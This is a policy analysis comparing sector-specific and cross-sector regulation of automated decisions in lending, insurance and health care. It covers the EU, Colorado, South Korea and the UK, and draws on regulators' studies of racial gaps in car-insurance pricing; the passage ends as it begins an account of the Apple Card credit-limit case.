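The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across sectors in Europe since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate the decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the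 decision.

Article 22 applies to every industry, including motor insurance, but its weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee looks at it before refusing the loan, the agency can argue that it only produced a number, and the bank can argue that a human decided.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA what it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender could not explain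 the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

The ruling reaches a firm upstream of the lender, which matters for the comparison with sector regulators. It also leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but a bank that treats the score as one of ten factors might not.

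In February 2025 the court went further in an Austrian case. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

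People can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court themselves. But an explanation of one woman's score does not show how the agency scores other women, and Article 22 gives her no right to that comparison.

California's privacy rules will include a similar control from January 1, 2027. It applies when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that a reviewer counts as human involvement only if that person can interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions. The covered areas do not include insurance, and smaller businesses are exempt.

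### South Korea's law in brief

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, before either the EU's high-risk duties or Colorado's new law. It regulates "high-impact" AI, and its definition names hiring and loan screening as examples but not insurance. Companies that offer such AI must tell users in advance, manage risks, provide for human supervision, and document their safety measures. They must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically feasible. They need only "endeavor" to carry out an impact assessment, which is a much weaker requirement than the EU's rule for lenders.

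The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would be trivial for a large bank. The duty to have an explanation ready may have more effect, since a customer or another regulator can use what the bank writes down.

### Colorado's first statute

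Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, resembled the EU's approach. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. It would have required lenders to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

Reasonable care is a flexible standard from negligence law. A firm can meet it and still cause harm. The statute made the standard more concrete by listing steps that would give a deployer a presumption of reasonable care. The deployer needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment at least once a year and after any major change to the system. It also had to review each system every year for algorithmic discrimination. If it found any, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

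The statute did not prescribe a particular comparison between groups or set a cutoff for how large a gap was acceptable. But a lender probably could not have carried out the yearly review without comparing its decisions for groups such as men and women.

Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which suggests that another law had to make the difference unlawful first. When the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit regulation in 2026, it may have narrowed the discrimination a Colorado lender would have had to look for. No court will now settle this question because the statute, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, was never implemented. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it.

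### What replaced it

Governor Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people who have already received a bad decision.

The new act applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision in one of the areas the act covers. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. The system does not have to make the decision alone, so the act covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR might miss. It applies to nonprofits and has no exemption for small firms.

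Colorado's act also excludes advertising and fraud prevention, so a model that flags suspicious claims would probably fall outside it even if the act did not defer to insurance law for that insurer. A higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than what similar consumers get and is likely to limit or fundamentally alter the person's access to the service. A borrower who pays slightly more because of a biased score may therefore have no rights under the act.

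A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data the system used. The person can have incorrect data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the system and must not simply default to its output.

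Deployers and developers must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a person who never receives an explanation cannot sue under the act. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the firm gets 60 days to fix it before facing any action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires at the start of 2030. A cure period is sensible for a missing web link, but it does little for an applicant whose explanation arrives months late, after she has lost the apartment or job.

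### The attorney general's draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanations and on the rights to correction and review. These rules matter a great deal because the act leaves important details open. For instance, it requires a description of the decision and of the system's role but does not expressly require the reasons for the decision.

The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on August 11 and filled that gap. A firm would have to give specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards." If the firm relied on an inference, such as a guess at someone's socioeconomic status from their address and past jobs, it would have to identify the inference and the data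 behind it. A firm that cannot explain how its system influenced the decision would violate the rules, which could deter lenders from using models they don't understand.

The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the revised rules presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. The Chamber objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a loan officer who reads the whole file may independently reach the same answer as the model. That can happen, but the lender can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only the lender has. Without the presumption,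 a firm could escape the act by having an employee approve every output.

The Chamber also wanted firms to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each one. Tracing every source through a chain of vendors could be expensive, and Crenshaw has a fair point about the draft's 15-day deadline for listing third parties that hold the data. But a person with a false debt on her file needs the name of the company that supplied it, because if only the lender corrects its copy, the supplier will sell the same error to the next lender.

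Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that businesses at the hearing pressed for more time to comply. The rules were still a draft then, and the Chamber expected the final text only shortly before the deadline. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged stronger rules. The October version kept the January 1 start date, but the attorney general promised in the cover letter to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

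Two reports could mislead firms about when the act takes effect. Davis Polk writes that it takes effect in January if the attorney general has finished the rules, but the act's effective-date clause has no such condition. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. But xAI filed that lawsuit in April against the 2024 statute, so it is a poor reason to ignore the new one.

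### One rejected loan application

A woman in Denver applies for a personal loan of $10,000. The lender's model gives her 52 points out of 100, and the lender refuses everyone below 60. The model deducts 5 points for an unpaid debt on her file that belongs to a stranger with the same name, and another 6 for an 18-month gap in her employment. She spent those months on parental leave. In this lender's data, people returning from leave repay as reliably as anyone else, but the model treats all gaps alike.

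Suppose the lender had 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants last year and approved 70% of the men and 60% of the women. If the model had treated parental leave separately, the lender would have approved 68% of the women. Because the model used the crude variable, the lender rejected 400 women it would otherwise have approved.

| Stage | SB 24-205, had it taken effect | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
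| Before the lender uses the model | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, a risk program and an impact assessment | No comparable duty |
| While the model is in use | A yearly review for discrimination, and a report to the attorney general if the lender finds any | Records for three years |
| Before her decision | A notice to her about the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
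| After the refusal | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | A description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, with details of the system and data on request |
| If her data are wrong | Correction | Correction |
| If she objects | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review to the extent commercially reasonable |

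The two statutes give her similar rights after the refusal. Either would help her find and remove the stranger's debt, which would raise her score to 57. She would still be three points short, because her employment record has no errors to correct.

A human reviewer could correct for the parental leave, but whether the reviewer has to depends on the rules. In one example in the August draft, a shop refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer can stop after finding that the model worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff. If a lender followed that example, the Denver applicant's review would end quickly, since the model in her case also worked as its developer intended. But the Colorado Department of Law also wrote that a reviewer would probably have to consider further evidence when a request suggests that the system used the wrong factors, so she has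 good reason to mention the leave in her request.

Even if she wins, the lender changes only one decision out of 400. The other 399 women would each have to ask for a review, and many would not know that the gap in their employment was worth contesting. The new act does not require the lender to add up these cases or ask why women fail more often, so it could send 10,000 accurate notices on time without ever calculating the 70% and 60% figures.

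The 2024 statute would have given the lender a reason to calculate the two rates before she applied. It might still have failed, because a lender could have written a superficial impact assessment or decided that a ten-point gap was lawful, and the attorney general might never have asked to see the file. But a careful lender that compared the rates would have noticed the gap and could have fixed the variable for everyone.

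The new act may also add less for borrowers than for other people. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, usually within 30 days, and lets consumers dispute errors in credit reports. The act mainly gives the Denver applicant the model's name and developer, the sources of data outside her credit report, and the chance of a human review. A tenant whose landlord sets her deposit by an algorithm, without using a credit report, may have had no right to any explanation before the act.

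### What discrimination law still adds

The Colorado General Assembly left existing discrimination law in place, and complying with its new AI act is no defense to a claim under that law. If a lender and the developer of its model are both at fault for unlawful discrimination under state law, each is liable for its own share. A contract that shifts one firm's liability for its own conduct to the other is void, so a developer that sells a biased lending tool cannot leave all the legal risk with the lender.

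The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids the lender to refuse the Denver applicant because she is a woman, and she can sue under it herself. But the lender did not use her sex. Its model penalized a gap in employment, and the harm to women is a disparate impact, which the CFPB's credit regulation no longer covers. She could argue that the statute itself still covers disparate impact, or that the gap served as a proxy for sex. She could also try a claim under state law. None of these claims is certain to succeed.

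If an employer had used the same variable to reject her for a job, she would have a stronger case under Title VII, and a mortgage applicant could bring a claim under the Fair Housing Act. Colorado's cross-sector act gives all three applicants much the same notice, but their protection against an unequal outcome still depends on the industry involved.

She would also need evidence. Her notice would show that the employment gap counted against her, but a disparate impact claim requires figures for both men and women. The lender may not have them, because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's sex or race outside mortgage lending. It could estimate sex from first names, much as insurers estimate race with BIFSG, but the new act does not require this. The records the act requires are those that show compliance, such as version numbers and change logs. If she already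 suspected enough to sue, her lawyers could demand the lender's past decisions and make the comparison themselves.

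## How sector rules and cross-sector laws are fitted together

When Colorado passed its cross-sector AI act, the state's insurers, lenders and hospitals already had to follow sector rules. A legislature in that position has to decide how much of the new law should apply to such organizations.

There are four common ways to combine sector and cross-sector oversight. The legislature can treat a firm as meeting the general law because a sector law covers it. Lawyers call this deemed compliance, and Colorado uses it for insurers. It can let a firm satisfy a single duty through what it already does under a sector law, as Colorado does for lenders' notices. It can write one general law and have each sector's regulator enforce it, as the EU does for banks and insurers. Or it can leave the rules to sector regulators and set up a central body to help them, roughly as Britain does.

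### Colorado's clause for insurers

Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, insurers and their affiliates count as compliant with the act in the practice of insurance if they are "subject to the requirements" of section 10-3-1104.9. That section contains the state's 2021 statute on insurers' algorithms and external consumer data.

The insurer only has to be covered by the 2021 statute to count as compliant with the cross-sector act. It doesn't have to show that it has obeyed the statute, filed a report or passed a test. If it ignored all of the commissioner's rules, it would be breaking insurance law but would still count as compliant with the act.

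The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* applies to nearly every company that insures individuals. It excludes surety bonds, most commercial insurance, and title insurance, which protects home buyers against flaws in their ownership. But it does cover insurers that sell business owners' or general liability policies costing $10,000 a year or less. After an adverse outcome, an insurer outside this 2021 statute must send the notice that the cross-sector act requires. The notice must explain the rights to correct data and ask for human review, which suggests that these insurers' customers have those rights too, although the wording leaves some doubt.

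The clause does not exempt an independent software firm that sells a pricing model to an insurer. If the firm marketed the model for such decisions, it apparently still has to give the insurer the documents the act requires from developers, which cover the model's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It must also announce material updates. Insurers that previously had to negotiate for this information may therefore benefit from a law that otherwise exempts them.

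The act also adds a sentence to the 2021 statute saying that the commissioner "may adopt new rules or update existing rules" on what insurers tell consumers. This lets the commissioner fill a gap in the statute, which lists what insurers must report to the commissioner, such as their data sources and the results of their risk management, but not what they must tell consumers. The power took effect when the governor signed the act in May 2026, more than seven months before the exemption for insurers begins. But the commissioner doesn't have to use it, whereas the attorney general must adopt rules on notices by January 1, 2027.

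### Deferring to unfinished rules

Colorado has not yet adopted its numerical bias test for insurers. The clause exempting insurers from the cross-sector act does not spare them a different bias test, because that act does not require anyone to test for bias. The same exemption from the 2024 statute's duty of reasonable care and yearly reviews would have mattered much more.

Customers lose an explanation and a review when an insurer counts as compliant with the cross-sector act because a sector statute covers it. Suppose a home insurer in Denver refuses to renew a woman's policy because a model that combines her credit score with aerial images of her roof gives the house a poor rating. The 2021 statute covers home insurance, so the insurer counts as compliant and does not have to describe the model's role to her or offer a human review. She has no right to information under the commissioner's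 governance rules either, because the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies only to individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. Federal credit-reporting law may entitle her to a notice that her credit report counted against her, but not to a review of the model's assessment of her roof.

A similar gap exists when a model uses no external data. A car insurer might reject a driver because of a model built only on the insurer's own claims records. The governance regulation does not cover that model. The cross-sector act would cover it, but the exemption applies to the insurer rather than the model, so neither law protects the driver.

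The commissioner can still act in these cases, because the 2021 statute bans unfair discrimination in any insurance practice and lets the commissioner investigate an insurer's use of any algorithm or predictive model without first adopting a testing rule. The woman with the roof could complain and hope for an investigation. If she sued instead, she could not use the division's copies of the insurer's filings under the statute, which makes them inadmissible in private lawsuits.

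The legislature could have avoided both gaps by exempting insurers only where a matching insurance rule existed. Home insurers would then have had to follow the attorney general's notice rules until the commissioner wrote some for home insurance. The commissioner can still use the new power to get much the same result for notices.

### Lenders and hospitals

The provision for lenders is much narrower. A lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law to meet Colorado's notice duties for the same decision, but only if the notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) omits this condition, so a bank that relied on this summary might think its existing letter was enough.

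The federal notice to the woman in Denver whose loan application failed might give an unpaid debt and the length of her employment as reasons. The lender could add a short statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using her rights under the act. She would then receive one letter instead of two. She could still correct the stranger's debt on her file and ask for a human review, and the lender would still have to keep records. She would have lost all of this if the legislature had copied the insurers' clause for lenders.

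The health-care exemption is closer to the one for insurers. Most of the act does not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. These organizations include most hospitals and doctors, and health insurers, which both exemptions cover. A health-care provider must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify, so a telehealth company that treats Coloradans from Texas does not qualify.

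A hospital has to tell patients in general terms that it uses "advanced technologies", and it can include this in its other notices about patients' rights. When it uses a model to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, such as discounted care, it must also describe the decision and the model's role, list the types of information used, and explain how to correct the data or request a review where one applies. But the hospital can provide this information in a general disclosure beforehand, so a patient refused a discount may never get a letter about her own case.

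This exemption is harder to defend than the one for insurers. Colorado's insurance statute addresses discrimination by algorithms, whereas HIPAA mainly protects the privacy and security of health information. A hospital could keep its records secure and still use a model that unfairly ranks patients for places in a treatment program. Other laws forbid discrimination in health care, but a patient who receives only a general notice may not learn that a model ranked her.

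### Financial supervisors under the EU's AI Act

The EU avoids some of these problems by keeping the general law in force and changing who enforces it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authority that supervises a bank or insurer also enforces the high-risk rules for AI systems the firm uses in direct connection with its financial services. A country may choose a different authority if it ensures that the two authorities coordinate. An insurer's hiring model is not directly connected with its insurance services, so another authority would normally oversee it.

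The arrangement gives financial supervisors strong powers over developers. They can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can also get the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient. When a French life insurer buys its pricing model from a software firm, the French supervisor can therefore go straight to that firm, whereas an American insurance examiner usually has to ask the insurer.

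According to *Recital 158* of the Act, supervisors can build these checks into their existing procedures. The recital also provides for limited exceptions to avoid overlap with the governance rules that banks and insurers already follow. A developer of a high-risk system normally has to run a quality-management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A bank or insurer that builds its own model meets most of this duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law, but it still has to manage the model's risks, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. A similar exception applies to a firm's duty to monitor a system built by someone else.

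These allowances are better designed than Colorado's clause. A European insurer benefits only if it complies with the financial rules, while a Colorado insurer benefits merely because the insurance statute applies to it. The European allowances also cover only procedures. The insurer must still put trained people in charge of the model and tell applicants about it, and must use representative data if it builds the model.

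Some duplication remains. The ECB (2026), which supervises how the euro area's large banks manage technology risk, noted in March that some of the AI Act's requirements may overlap with financial law or be met by complying with it. The ECB and the national authority enforcing the Act could both question a large bank about the same credit-scoring model. The ECB called for close coordination, and Article 74 of the Act already provides for national authorities to pass on relevant findings without delay.

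The July 2026 amendment avoided adding a third overseer for financial institutions. It gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over certain AI systems, but the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions. National authorities supervise the excepted cases, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

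A financial supervisor may still be a poor judge of discrimination. Much of its work is checking whether firms can pay what they owe, and overcharging a minority group rarely threatens that. The AI Act gives the supervisor the means to look for discrimination, but someone on its staff has to know how to use them.

### EIOPA's opinion on other insurance models

Car insurance is outside the AI Act's high-risk list, so existing insurance law mainly governs the use of AI there. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) advises national supervisors, including the Central Bank of Ireland (William Fry, *Integrating AI Systems*), on how to apply that law to AI. The opinion sets no new requirements and does not cover high-risk systems. In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) said it wanted supervision to become more consistent across countries.

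Under the opinion, an insurer first assesses how much harm each AI system could do. It considers how many customers the system affects, how independently the system acts, and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. Car insurance calls for extra care because it is compulsory. The insurer then chooses safeguards proportionate to the risk. It should make "reasonable efforts" to remove bias from its data, including unlawful proxies, and regularly monitor the results. A footnote repeats the Commission's view that car insurers may price by engine size, but adds that they may not price by the driver's height or weight, which also differ between men and women.

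EIOPA's opinion suggests fairness metrics for riskier uses, warns that some group metrics can conflict with actuarial fairness, and tells insurers to adopt the metrics that best suit their business. The car insurer in the earlier two-area example, which charges 440 and 660, would fail demographic parity. But because neighbors pay the same price, it could pass "individual fairness", which EIOPA illustrates with customers of the same risk profile paying the same premium. The insurer could report only the metric that its prices already satisfy, unless the supervisor asked for the others.

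Customers should know when they are dealing with an AI system. If the system influences a decision that matters to them, they can ask for a plain explanation of how. A driver is unlikely to ask if she doesn't know that a model set her premium.

Insurance law covers some models that the AI Act may not. EIOPA cites European Commission guidelines under which some systems based on well-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, are not AI. A life insurer with a simple pricing formula might therefore argue that the Act does not apply, even though life insurance is on the Act's high-risk list. European insurance law requires suitable governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

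EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors are doing two years after the opinion's publication, which means from August 2027.

### Central support and new powers for existing regulators

The United Kingdom had no cross-sector AI statute in early December 2026. Its regulators apply the principles of the 2023 white paper through their existing powers. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and promised £10 million to improve their technical skills. It also began setting up a central team to look for risks that cross sectors or fall between them.

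The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the main regulator of how insurance firms treat their customers. Since July 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to offer retail customers fair value and to monitor whether some groups get worse outcomes than others. The duty applies to both life and car insurance, whether a person or a model sets the price.

Britain also has general laws that partly cover algorithmic decisions. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless a firm can show that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Data-protection law, which has its own regulator, lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But Parliament has still not required regulators to apply the AI principles, a duty that Gikay found missing from the white paper.

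The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, proposed in 2024 that the federal government build up its ability to deal with AI risks across sectors. This could include keeping registries of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits, while sector regulators continued to hold firms in their own industries accountable. For example, if a scoring tool wrongly rejected tenants in Ohio and an insurer in Denver later started using it, an insurance examiner there could find the incident in the registry. An insurance department could not easily do this alone, since the first failure may happen in an industry it doesn't oversee. The examiner would still need the legal power to act on what the registry showed.

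In *A Comprehensive and Distributed Approach to AI Regulation*, published by Brookings in August 2023, Alex Engler proposed that Congress allow federal agencies such as the CFPB and the EEOC to demand data, code and documents from both developers and deployers of algorithms. An agency could then write binding rules for a whole category of algorithms, such as those that screen résumés.

To do so, the agency would have to show that the category could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunities or essential services, that it affects enough people, and that it falls within the agency's existing authority. Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000 people, or more than 25% of a particular group, such as the members of one occupation. The agency could then require explanations, correction of data, a non-algorithmic alternative or protection against disparate impact, depending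 on the risks it found.

The proposal deals well with vendors. Engler pointed out that the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a firm that sells a biased hiring tool, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act technically excluded vendors of algorithmic credit scores. One investigation of a vendor could improve decisions at hundreds of employers or banks.

Engler also made a good argument against a central regulator for algorithms. In most important decisions, people and software work together. If a loan officer overrules a model for some applicants and follows it for others, the lending regulator would supervise the officer and the central regulator would supervise the model, even though each applicant receives a single decision. The central regulator would also know less about lending than the lending regulator does.

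The proposal's biggest problem is speed. Engler cited a Government Accountability Office review of sixteen federal rules, which found that they took four years on average. At that pace, an agency that wrote five rules for algorithms one after another would need about twenty years. Colorado's insurance commissioner, with a mandate from the legislature and only one industry to cover, has had a draft test since 2023 but still has not adopted it. Engler suggested pairing the proposal with a few rights that apply to all algorithms, including disclosure and non-discrimination, which people could enforce in court while the agencies worked on detailed rules. Even then, the proposal would leave out most insurance, because Engler's list contains only federal agencies and the states regulate insurance.

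### The costs of duplication and of gaps

Duplicate paperwork is usually a small cost. The Denver lender in the earlier example refused 3,500 of its 10,000 applicants in a year. If a second letter cost $2 to prepare and send, the duplicates would cost $7,000. Conflicting instructions would cost the lender much more. If one agency told it to stop counting gaps in employment and another insisted on a model that used every predictor of repayment, the lender might have to rebuild its model and still break one agency's rules.

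Overlap can also weaken protection, because if two agencies can both investigate a scoring tool, each may leave it to the other. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) favors regulation by existing agencies but warns that it may fragment when a technology concerns several of them.

A firm that has to do the same work twice knows it and can complain to the legislature, but people whom neither the sector rules nor the cross-sector law protects often don't know it. The Denver homeowner might assume that every insurer's refusal letter is as brief as hers. Colorado's act reflects this difference. It carefully spares lenders, schools and hospitals from sending duplicate notices, but does nothing for customers whose insurer is exempt even though the commissioner hasn't yet written any rules for its type of insurance.

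### Two insurance models in three places

Suppose one company sells life and car insurance in Colorado, Ireland and the UK, and prices both with machine-learning models that use location and other external data. The table assumes that Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties have taken effect, and that Colorado has not yet adopted a bias test or new notice rules for insurers.

| Model | Who oversees it | What the insurer must test | What the customer learns |
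|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, life | Insurance commissioner | That the data and model suit their purpose and keep performing well; no numerical bias test | Enough to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision |
| Colorado, car | Insurance commissioner, who also receives the rates | The same, with evidence that prices reflect expected losses | The same |
| Ireland, life | Central Bank of Ireland, unless the state names another authority for the AI Act | Data for bias, if it builds the model; effects on fundamental rights before first use | That a high-risk AI system is involved; an explanation on request if the decision does serious harm |
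| Ireland, car | Central Bank of Ireland, under insurance law | Results, in proportion to risk, with fairness metrics where appropriate | The AI system's influence on an important decision, on request |
| UK, life | FCA for treatment of customers | Whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes | How to contest a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits on using health data |
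| UK, car | FCA for treatment of customers | The same | How to contest such a decision |

None of the three places sets a maximum price gap between groups, so an insurer that does all the testing in the table still has to decide for itself how large a gap is too large.

Because the high-risk list covers only one of the two Irish models, the company's life-insurance applicants learn about the AI system without asking, while its motor-insurance customers have to request an explanation of the system's influence. Yet drivers need insurance by law and can't respond to an unfair price by going without. In the UK, the FCA can ask whether one group of customers is doing worse with either product. The company may be unable to answer for ethnicity if it has never recorded its customers' ethnic groups.

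## Which model has caught more harm

No study appears to have compared the same outcomes at similar firms using similar algorithms, some under a sector regulator and others under a cross-sector law. The cross-sector AI laws also have little record so far, because the main duties in Colorado and the EU have not yet taken effect and South Korea's grace period on fines is still running. Europe's privacy law is older, but its best-known ruling on algorithms, the SCHUFA case, was about who must explain a credit score and did not establish that the score was biased.

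The evidence consists of a handful of cases, two large studies by regulators, and one city's experience with compulsory audits. Insurance regulators have done most of the measuring. But it has mostly been state attorneys general and private plaintiffs who have made firms pay or change a model because of bias, using general consumer-protection and discrimination law.

### Two regulators measure car-insurance prices

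In Washington, DC, the insurance department's actuaries review and approve all rates for private car insurance. The department had examined some insurers' pricing models and found that they worked as intended, but it could not tell whether they were unintentionally biased. So it ordered every car insurer in the city to send it data for 2019 to 2021. It hired ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing firm that had also advised Colorado, to estimate customers' race with BIFSG.

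The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* covers policies with one driver and one vehicle, which are 64% of the city's car policies. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. The $326 gap between Black and white drivers fell only to $271 when ORCAA accounted for driving record, the ages of the driver and the car, coverage limits and several other factors.

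Those factors did not include the cost of the drivers' claims, which the department analyzed separately on a subset of 237,595 policies. Black drivers in the subset paid an average of $1,024 and cost their insurers $612 in claims, while white drivers paid $710 and cost $256. Before expenses, insurers kept about $413 of the average Black driver's premium and $453 of the average white driver's. An insurer accused of overcharging Black drivers as a group would have a good defense under the expected-loss standard.

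The defense holds for the average but not necessarily for each rating factor. More than 80% of drivers in every racial group made no claim, and pricing by credit score could still overcharge careful Black drivers if the score acts as a proxy for race. To test this, the department would have needed to compare the losses of Black and white drivers with the same credit scores, discounts and other rating characteristics. It had not collected data on credit scores or home-ownership discounts, both of which it considers likely causes of the gap.

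The department wrote that it had no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers are riskier. It suggested that bad roads, a lack of off-street parking and uneven traffic enforcement might explain some of the differences in claims and driving records. That may well be right, but an insurer has to pay for a car damaged on a badly lit street however well its owner drives. The department therefore suggested considering remedies outside insurance, such as better infrastructure or tax credits.

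BIFSG's errors also affect these figures, because ORCAA gave each driver the single most likely label. In North Carolina, such errors exaggerated the gap for Black drivers, partly because prices there depended on ZIP code. DC bars insurers from pricing by territory, so this effect should be weaker there, although credit scores also vary between neighborhoods.

In their questionnaire responses, none of the insurers indicated that they had taken any steps to reduce potential bias before using a rating factor, or even to check whether the factor was correlated with race. An individual customer could not have learned this, and a regulator that waited for complaints probably wouldn't have either.

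The study did not change any prices. The department set no limit on an acceptable gap and proposed further work, including a "balancing test" that would weigh how well a factor predicts losses against how far it acts as a proxy for race. Publication was also slow. The department held its first hearing in June 2022. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter Calling for Swift Release of Report on Unfair Bias* (2024) complained that a report expected in January 2024 was still under review at the mayor's office. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) published a draft that May, with data from 23 insurers, and the final findings in November. The insurers' trade body, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (2024), responded that the methodology was flawed and that the results did not show unfair discrimination anyway.

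In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice, which helps people with debts, was the first to raise the question. It analyzed what more than 18,000 of its clients spent on car insurance. *Discriminatory Pricing*, by Hann, Lynn and colleagues, recounts that people of color reported spending £250 a year more than white people. Citizens Advice also found higher quotes in areas with large Black and South Asian populations, and in March 2022 it called the difference the "ethnicity penalty". Its 2024 update put the figure at £307 after accounting for gender, age, income and disability. The charity had no data on claims, and people who seek help with debt are not typical drivers.

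The FCA had already asked the major motor insurers how they avoided unlawful discrimination. The insurers replied that they neither collected data on ethnicity nor used it in pricing. The FCA's researchers, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, then analyzed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024 for *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. The researchers had no data on individual customers' ethnicity, so they used census figures for each customer's neighborhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

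Premiums rose steeply with a neighborhood's minority share, but so did the claims costs that insurers expected. Most of the difference in premiums disappeared when the researchers compared policies with similar expected costs, customer ages and policy features. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. The gap between Luton and a hypothetical all-white area was almost £300 before these adjustments and £28 after them. The remaining difference was statistically significant, and the researchers suggested that it might reflect overheads or risks missing from the insurers' cost estimates.

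This is good evidence that insurers do not add large extra margins in minority neighborhoods. It is much weaker evidence about proxy discrimination, because the main adjustment uses the insurers' own cost estimates. The insurer in the earlier two-area example charges exactly what it expects to lose in each area, so this kind of analysis would find no unexplained gap in its prices, even though they include a proxy effect. Checking the estimates against actual claims, as Barakov and colleagues tried to do, would not help, because the actual losses would match the estimates. Only data on individuals' ethnicity could separate the two effects.

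The actual claims data were also poor. More than half of the values were missing or zero, and the researchers could not always tell whether a zero meant no claim. The sample underrepresented neighborhoods with many minority residents.

The two studies' headline figures, $271 and £28, are far apart, but both studies found large differences in price and in claims. The DC department left claims out of its main adjustment, while the British researchers included expected claims in theirs. Neither study could show whether insurers were using permitted variables as proxies for race.

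### Two investigations of lenders

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

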